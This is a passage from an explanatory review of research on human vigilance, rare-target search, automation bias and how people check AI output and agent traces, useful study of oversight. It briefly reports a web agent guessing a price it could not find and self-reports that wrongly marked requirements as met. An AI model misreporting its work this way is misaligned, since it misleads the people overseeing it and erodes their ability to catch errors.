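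McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults with signals of varying strength. They found evidence that over time people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, became less sensitive and lapsed more often. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people and found support only for the changes in criterion and lapses. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then tested 356 people in conditions meant to reduce sensitivity, with 40 items a minute and visual noise. They found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, and traced an earlier study's apparent evidence for it to a badly specified model.

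Two other experiments had similar results. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes a clear fall in detection to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, lapses and a change in how people guess. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also found that people's criterion shifted during a continuous performance task.

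For the tasks tested this way, the depletion theory now looks weaker than its rivals. This is fairly good news for human review, because people who have become too strict or inattentive can still recognise an error when they look for it. The evidence doesn't show whether they lapse from boredom, because something else seems more worthwhile, or both.

### From watching a clock to reading AI output

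Most of the conditions that make detection decline are absent when someone reads an AI-drafted brief or a code change, because the text is varied and stays in view, and the reader sets the pace. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that control over the pace helps, and a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time. They also discuss Hancock's argument that the decline is largely a product of laboratories, where someone else imposes the monitoring task. But they also cite declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

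Experiments with symbols have produced less consistent results than those with lights and tones. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when people looked for pairs whose digits differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise. In some experiments that found a decline, the symbols were hard to see, so visual difficulty may have caused the decline.

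*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* describes an experiment that Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed to avoid that problem. They told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a set of four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set showed normal or malicious activity. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious, but varied enough that no single number was conclusive. One set in five showed malicious activity.

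Among the 180 people analysed, detection fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, a change too small to distinguish from none. The lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people became better at estimating the average, which helped offset the lapses. The same laboratory had found robust declines on sensory tasks with the same share of signals, one in five. But 12 minutes is short, and AI errors are usually much rarer than the signals in this experiment.

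A longer experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, did find a decline with letters and numbers. Fifty-two people watched 16 labelled targets on a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for a particular change in the labels that occurred ten times each half hour. They took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on. Slower detection may do no harm when a reviewer is checking a contract, but it can when the reviewer has to stop an AI agent before it deletes a file.

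The risk therefore depends on the kind of review. Watching a live log of an agent's actions is much like Mackworth's test, because the reviewer doesn't control the pace. Approving a stream of short, similar requests is also closer to that test than reading a legal brief is. People reading a document can still miss errors, because someone whose mind has wandered may turn the page without going back. Even at a comfortable pace, a reviewer's criterion for flagging errors can shift once they have learned that errors are rare.

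### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or a telephone call during the watch, could reduce or eliminate the decline. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people monitored a clock-like dial while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

The telephone call is informative because talking to someone isn't resting. If an interruption works by bringing a wandering mind back to the task, rotating reviewers between different kinds of work might help as much as a break, without losing working time. If reviewers have instead run down a mental resource, they would need rest or work that draws on a different one. The evidence against depletion favours rotation, but this is an inference, because the experiments tested interruptions and not rotation.

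Most of the decline in detection comes in the first 20 to 35 minutes, so cutting an unbroken watch from four hours to two would probably improve average detection only a little. Interruptions within each half hour should help more.

Whether breaks are worthwhile depends on the error rate. Suppose breaks take up a tenth of the example firm's review time and keep the catch rate at 80% instead of 70%. At the start, they take about 83 hours a month and prevent 50 escaped errors, which would waste 500 hours at ten hours each. When the firm has ten times as many outputs and a tenth of the error rate, the breaks still prevent 50 escaped errors but take about 830 hours, so they are no longer worthwhile unless each error does more harm.

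Mackworth could also reduce or eliminate the decline by telling people how well they were doing. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that periodic feedback reduced it too, by an amount that depended on people's cognitive ability. Planting known errors in AI output would give reviewers such feedback and might also keep their criterion for reporting an error from becoming too strict. But Gawron warns that false signals can resemble crying wolf and give operators a mistaken idea of the system's condition, so a firm should tell reviewers promptly which errors it planted.

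Vigilance can also decline in pairs, so adding a second person does not fully solve the problem. Gawron cites Wiener's 1980 study of midair collisions, which found lapses of vigilance by both the pilot and the air traffic controller.

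## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in most vigilance experiments soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Psychologists have therefore tested separately whether people miss rare things that stay in view, and found that they do.

### Tools in a simulated suitcase

The best-known experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), imitated airport baggage screening. People searched for tools on a noisy background, and a tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of images (described in Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*). When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar,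 Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

Some of those misses could be slips of the finger, since someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again despite having seen the target. In one laboratory the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that other researchers could not reproduce this.

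### Demanding more evidence and giving up sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that a searcher changes two decision criteria when targets are rare. The searcher examines one object after another and demands more evidence before deciding that an object is the target. The searcher also reaches the *quitting threshold* sooner, which is the point at which they stop looking and answer "absent".

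Wolfe and Van Wert also ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as a looser criterion predicts, and sensitivity did not vary with prevalence. They did not answer "present" any faster, so hurried, habitual answers can't explain the whole effect.

Eye tracking supports the idea that people give up sooner when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers then look at fewer objects per image. But Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could not stop early and had little chance to slip, and they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

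In AI review, a log of opened documents would reveal only one of the two changes, quitting early, as when a reviewer opens three of a brief's ten citations. It would not reveal that a reviewer's criterion for reporting an error is too strict, because such a reviewer could open all ten, notice that one case doesn't quite support the argument and let it pass.

### When a stricter criterion is a mistake

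Signal detection theory can show how much a stricter criterion costs. Let d′ be sensitivity, the distance between the average evidence from faulty and sound outputs, measured in standard deviations. Let c be the criterion, with zero halfway between the two averages. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If d′ is 2 and the reviewer moves c from 0 to 1, hits fall from 84% to 50% and false alarms from 16% to 2%.

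Whether that shift makes review worse depends on how common errors are and how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the stricter reviewer misses 17 more errors and sends back 129 fewer sound outputs. The shift is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only five are wrong, the reviewer misses about 1.7 more errors and sends back 135 fewer sound outputs, which raises that threshold to about 79 times.

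The best criterion is c = ln β / d′, where β is the ratio of required evidence from the previous section. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and counting only the costs of mistakes, it works out as follows:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c, 5% of outputs wrong | Hits | False alarms | Best c, 0.5% wrong | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 32% | 0.7% | 2.6 | 5% | 0.01% |
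| 60 | −0.6 | 94% | 34% | 0.6 | 66% | 5% |
| 600 | −1.7 | 99.7% | 77% | −0.6 | 94% | 33% |

The middle row applies when a missed error wastes ten hours and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Here a reviewer should require more evidence before flagging an error as the AI improves, even though hits fall from 94% to 66%. But if errors become ten times rarer and each does ten times the harm, the best criterion hardly changes, and a reviewer who requires more evidence anyway is making a mistake. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* illustrates the first point with lions, which are too rare in Minneapolis to justify much effort looking for them.

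The same arithmetic applies to the example firm, whose reviewers at first caught 80% of errors and raised false alarms on 1% of sound outputs. That implies a d′ of about 3.2. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the costs stay the same, the ideal adjustment lowers their catch rate to about 54%, and they miss 230 of the 500 errors.

People may well adjust less than that. In the 2005 experiment, someone who had a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence and wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would have missed about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, but the participants missed 30%. So a sensible response to rarity probably wouldn't lower the firm's catch rate to 30%, as in the earlier table, unless reviewers also gave up sooner or fell into the vicious circle that Gawron describes.

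### What 29 publications found

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of these experiments so far. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when 40–60% of images contained targets with their performance when 1–30% did.

The average change in criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Here g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and the minus sign means that people were stricter when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, the typical person searching for rare targets was stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Sensitivity changed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.37). On average, then, people could still tell targets from non-targets but were less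 willing to report the targets.

Experiments differed a good deal in the size of the shift. Caruso and colleagues estimate that 95% of future experiments would find a value between −3.50 and −0.10, which runs from an enormous change to almost none. They looked for characteristics that might explain the spread:

- **Feedback:** The shift was larger by 0.97 when people learned after every image whether they had been right, though the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback after a whole block of images made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication.
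- **Size of the drop in prevalence:** Each further percentage point between the two conditions added about 0.054 to the shift.
- **Expertise:** Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.
- **Type of image and time limits:** Neither made a reliable difference.

The shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when journals favor striking results and researchers don't submit weak ones. Caruso and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to real differences between experiments. They also found about 140 effects that met their criteria but could get usable data for fewer than half. A great many null results would have to be missing to cancel a shift this large, so we can be much more confident about its direction than its size.

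### Below one per cent

Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. This is a serious gap for AI review, because the drop in prevalence that matters may be from 5% to 0.5%. If the criterion shifts by a constant 0.054 per percentage point, that drop adds only about 0.24 standard deviations. If each tenfold drop has a similar effect, the drop from 5% to 0.5% matters about as much as the drop from 50% to 5%. The formula for the best criterion is much closer to the second pattern, since it depends on the logarithm of the odds.

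The main evidence on very rare targets comes from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players spotted it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They spotted 27% of the items from the 30 types that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

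Rarity may not account for all of this very large drop. Players had had less practice at recognising the rarest items, and some of those items may have been harder to see. The percentages also describe how often each type of item appeared, not how often a bag contained anything illegal. So the closest parallel in AI review is an unusual kind of error, such as a reversed sign in a spreadsheet formula, which a reviewer who finds plenty of typos could still miss.

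### When people widen the category instead

People can also start to count more things as targets when targets become rare. In experiments that Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people saw coloured dots one at a time and judged whether each was blue. The dots ranged from blue to purple, and the share from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Their judgements shifted in much the same way when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. Levari and colleagues named this effect *prevalence-induced concept change*.

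Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that one task can produce both the low-prevalence effect and what looks like its opposite. They analysed data from 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from half to a tenth after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't.

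Lyu and colleagues think that people try to behave consistently and use whatever information they have. Without feedback, a person notices only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may start saying it more. With feedback, the person learns that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and says "blue" less.

In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began without feedback also widened the category. Those who had just finished the set with feedback did not, and seemed to keep the strict standard they had learned.

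The reversal may be weaker when people search a cluttered image. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rarer. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which rarity made people stricter only with feedback and did not make them reliably more lenient without it.

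### What reviewers of AI output find out

People who review AI output rarely learn right away whether they were right. If a lawyer approves a brief that misdescribes a case, the mistake may come to light months later or never. The evidence so far suggests that this lack of immediate feedback should protect the catch rate to some extent. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for settings where feedback is rare.

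But reviewers do get feedback when they object. A programmer who flags a nonexistent bug hears about it from a colleague within the hour, but hears nothing after approving a real one. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, having objections steadily refuted, as at the example firm, should make reviewers stricter about what they count as an error. Their experiments gave feedback on every answer or on none, so they did not test feedback on objections alone.

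Reviewers can also get feedback by looking things up themselves. A reviewer who checks 200 citations and finds them all genuine has a fair idea of how rare invented ones are, and may stop checking.

Concept change seems most likely where an error is a matter of degree. Deciding whether a summary is misleading, or whether code is too hard to maintain, is like deciding whether a purplish dot is blue. A citation is either real or invented, so reviewers have little room to widen that category. Reviewers who judge matters of degree without feedback may start to object to trivial flaws as the AI improves, which would waste time but would not let a greater number of serious errors through. The low-prevalence effect seems a better guide to clear-cut errors that a reviewer has to search for. All of this extrapolates from experiments with pictures and dots to the review of documents.

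### Planting targets

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some that failed: making people wait before answering, showing them half of the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out the parts they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

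Inserting short bursts of frequent targets has worked better. Peltier and Becker report that this was the only one of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 that raised detection. In the middle of a long search for rare targets, people did a short block in which half of the images contained a target, and they received feedback on each image. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

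Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with *probe trials*, which are planted targets scattered among the real images, with feedback after each. Their 102 participants searched for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the real images. Adding 50 planted trials to 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets. Scattering the planted targets worked about as well as putting the extra trials in one block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

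In two later experiments, people looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of real displays. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in the first experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the second. Eye tracking in the first experiment showed that people inspected about as many letters as before, but the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5% because they had learned where to look.

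However, when every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Planting wrong figures in AI-drafted reports might therefore help reviewers find wrong figures but not missing liabilities. An employer would need planted errors that resemble the AI's real mistakes, and would have to update them as the AI changes.

The experiments with two letters also used many planted targets, one for every three real displays. At that ratio, the example firm would add about 33,000 planted errors to its 100,000 monthly outputs, which would take another 2,800 hours to review. If the catch rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, 38 fewer errors would escape, or one for about every 73 hours of added review. That would be worthwhile if each error wasted a hundred hours, but not if it wasted ten. The gain could be larger at a 0.5% error rate, because more errors would otherwise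 escape. Fewer planted errors might also be enough.

The low false-alarm rate may not carry over either. A T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that harder judgments could produce more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted cases) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Hospitals and airports have used both second readers and planted cases in practice, with less clear results.

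### Misleading feedback, rewards and other remedies

Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. This group missed far fewer cancers than people who received no feedback (a difference of 1.63 standard deviations), but raised many more false alarms (1.29 standard deviations). Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. People who read that they were better than average performed like those without feedback.

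In a follow-up, Kunar and colleagues told people that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms rose again, but this time misses did not reliably fall. Using this method on reviewers would also mean lying to them, and it would presumably stop working once they found out.

Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses when people looked for letters, but not when they looked for cancers. Reading a passage about the harm done by missed and mistaken diagnoses reduced missed cancers by 0.87 standard deviations, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

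Rewards sometimes help people find rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues offered larger rewards for rarer targets, which reduced the effect of rarity without removing it. They cite one earlier study in which rewards restored the detection of rare targets and two with contradictory results. Real reviewers may therefore respond to bounties less reliably than the simulated ones in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

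Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which changing the question removed the low-prevalence effect. Instead of saying whether a target was present, people picked the item that most resembled it. When there was a target, they often picked it, but they also picked something in every image without one. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether their pick really was a target, the effect came back.

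That drawback is too serious for an airport, but might be acceptable for some AI output. A reviewer could check the most doubtful-looking claim in each draft against a source, instead of relying on their own criterion for what counts as an error. The extra lookup would take a few minutes per draft, but it would not catch an error that looks perfectly plausible.

An employer can also choose reviewers who are good at this kind of search. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that accuracy with common targets correlated at 0.67 with accuracy when only 10% of displays had a target. Together with measures of visual memory, vigilance, attention and introversion, accuracy with common targets accounted for more than half of the variation between people. Those who scored well found more targets without raising more false alarms, and took longer before deciding that nothing was there. Testing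 a reviewer on a batch full of errors takes far fewer items than waiting for rare ones to turn up, but nobody knows whether people who are good at finding a T among Ls are also good at finding a wrong number in a contract.

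## Experiments on people checking machine advice

In the search experiments, people judged images without advice. Someone reviewing AI output sees the machine's answer, which can change where they look and what they decide. *Over-reliance* means that wrong advice leads people to do worse than they would have done alone. *Under-reliance* means that they reject correct advice. An average score can hide both, because a tool may raise overall accuracy while lowering the catch rate. The most useful experiments therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

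### Simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

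People whose only task was monitoring noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. So complacency appeared when people had other work and the machine's reliability stayed constant. Someone who glances at an AI agent between other tasks is in a similar position. But the comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so the finding doesn't show that people monitor a 99% reliable machine less well than a 90% reliable one.

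In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the results cause for alarm about cockpit design. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could detect every error by glancing at them.

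| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka calls it an omission error when a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. (Williams, discussing legal drafts, used the same terms for the AI's own mistakes.) Omission errors could occur wherever software flags problems for a human reviewer. If a tool highlights the suspicious clauses in a contract, the reviewer may skim the rest.

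With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would raise total accuracy if it were wrong on fewer than about 20% of events. An organisation that counts all mistakes equally should therefore adopt such an aid, even though people will miss many problems they would have noticed without it.

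The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so they did not over-trust it in the sense used in Lijo's model. They still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Telling reviewers the true error rate may therefore not be enough to restore their catch rate. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

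### Second people, warnings and training

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some heard during training that they must verify its instructions, and others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. Only the training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, from 3.8 out of six with ordinary training to 2.6. People who had that training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no detectable difference, though the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Two reviewers who are both busy with other tasks may be little better than one.

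Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research reports that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. It concludes that automation bias also affects teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is slightly more hopeful, suggesting that the right training reduces the problem by about a third. But the students were novices in a session of little more than an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last.

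### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

Language models can give reviewers a verdict, the reasons for it and the evidence behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of these help. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict with a confidence score.

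The experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdict was wrong on about 40% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
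| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | reliably worse than with no help |
| Search results only | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | no reliable change | no reliable change |

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained the most when the fact-checker was right and lost the most when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The interface had warned them in several places that the material could mislead. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that worked in one case without doing harm in the other, and they raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

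A likely reason is that reviewers have to weigh a quotation themselves, while a verdict with a fluent argument also gives them the conclusion. But the benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who had more practice by then, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the hard sentences, and people who saw the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, did worse than people with no help. A firm that tests its review software on new staff could therefore choose a design that makes experienced staff less accurate.

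Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed participants the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure on all 122 questions, and its own answer was right on only 37.7% of them. With these suggestions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

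Xu and colleagues' interpretation of this as over-reliance seems too strong, because people who saw the suggestions did no worse on the AI's mistakes than people who didn't. The suggestions did little to help people catch those mistakes. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance. The method suits yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a transaction looks fraudulent, better than it suits drafts, because a lawyer can't form an independent view of what a brief should contain without doing much of the work of writing it. The AI saves no time if making the first decision takes as long as the original task.

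### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Reviewers may also do better if they see only the outputs the AI is least sure about. This raises the prevalence of errors without anyone planting them. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong on about 12% of all 1,918 sentences but on 40% of the 280 doubtful ones. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, people should be more alert when reading only the doubtful sentences than when reading everything.

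On its own, the fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 doubtful sentences without help, with a majority vote settling each one, and to 91.3% when they saw the quotations. The published percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, only about 111 of them among the doubtful sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that no person checked, and they made up three-quarters of the errors that remained when reviewers saw the quotations.

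The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried it on nearly 1,600 questions from eight collections, covering academic knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the best combination with human answers reached 69.3%. The experiment was far too small to show whether that gain was real. On the three collections that tested whether people could spot deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

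Even perfect routing of questions between the AI and people would have raised accuracy to only about 78%, because the AI was wrong while a majority of people were right on just 8.9% of questions. These people were lay workers, and the questions included graduate-level science, so experts might have added more.

Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer only the parts on which the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by about 42 points on the graduate-level science questions, and didn't change on deception. In the deception task, the AI had divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and left out the question that mattered, whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People couldn't catch errors on that question because they were never asked it.

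### Reading an agent's record of its work

AI agents usually produce a *trace*, which records their steps, their stated reasons and the pages they visited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find errors in such traces. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web for its user.

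In the opening study, people asked the agent to carry out tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

The next study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. But people's explanations suggest that the flowchart has a real weakness. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the process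 looked reasonable, and an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the checklist and tested it against the original trace. Each person judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the eight were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8, but the study had so few people that the true increase could be close to zero or much larger.

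Working back from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because false alarms fell from two to none. People also found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident in the answers they had wrongly accepted. The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because they were based on the agent's own report and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly said it was.

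### Reviewers who caught most of the mistakes

Reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond, as usually happens when companies sue over unpaid debts. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case.

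The AI assistant judged whether a case met each of seven requirements and linked each answer to highlighted passages in the court file. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Students using the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly on average, compared with 88% without it, and took 26% less time.

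Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but don't give an overall rate. The assistant helped most clearly when plaintiffs asked for more than their original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of 18 such claims, while those without it rejected 11. The assistant made no real difference on another requirement, evidence of the debtor's address. Students with it caught 12 of 19 defects, and those without it caught 13.

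The assistant showed both its verdict and its evidence, a combination that caused over-reliance among the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. The students may have fared better because they could confirm a payment date from one highlighted line, while the fact-checkers often had to decide whether several web pages supported a sentence. If so, showing a verdict does less harm when a check is quick and conclusive.

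Conditions in the study were also better than in the court. Students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, and they did the job for only one evening. In a random sample of more than 90 requests that the court had handled without the assistant, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the six on the audited requirements. Students working without the assistant rejected about three-quarters of seriously defective cases, so time and a checklist may matter as much as AI help.

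### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make good output worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a score from a fictitious lie detector, on a scale from confidently deceptive to confidently truthful. The detector was right 89% of the time for half of the participants and 54% of the time for the others. Participants then gave their own score on the same scale.

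The researchers measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen true account would score as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector achieved 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its scores. The poor detector went from 0.54 to 0.57, which is not a reliable change.

People disagreed with the detector most when it flagged someone as lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate detector's lie verdicts an average of 17 points towards "truthful", but its "truthful" verdicts only about 3 points the other way. They also changed lie verdicts more when the detector's confidence was higher. Part of that pattern may come from the scale, since a score near one end has room to move only towards the other, but the scale can't explain why people resisted lie verdicts so much more than "truthful" ones. Loconte and colleagues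 suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the detector changed its scores more.

Most people do little better than chance at telling written lies from truth, so participants knew little that could help them improve the scores. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero, and their adjustments mostly added noise. The experiment measured an instance of Bainbridge's "impossible task."

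As the AI improves, it takes less under-reliance for review to add more errors than it removes. Suppose reviewers replace the AI's answer whenever they object, and catch 80% of its errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces total errors as long as reviewers wrongly replace fewer than 4.2% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, that limit falls to 0.4%.

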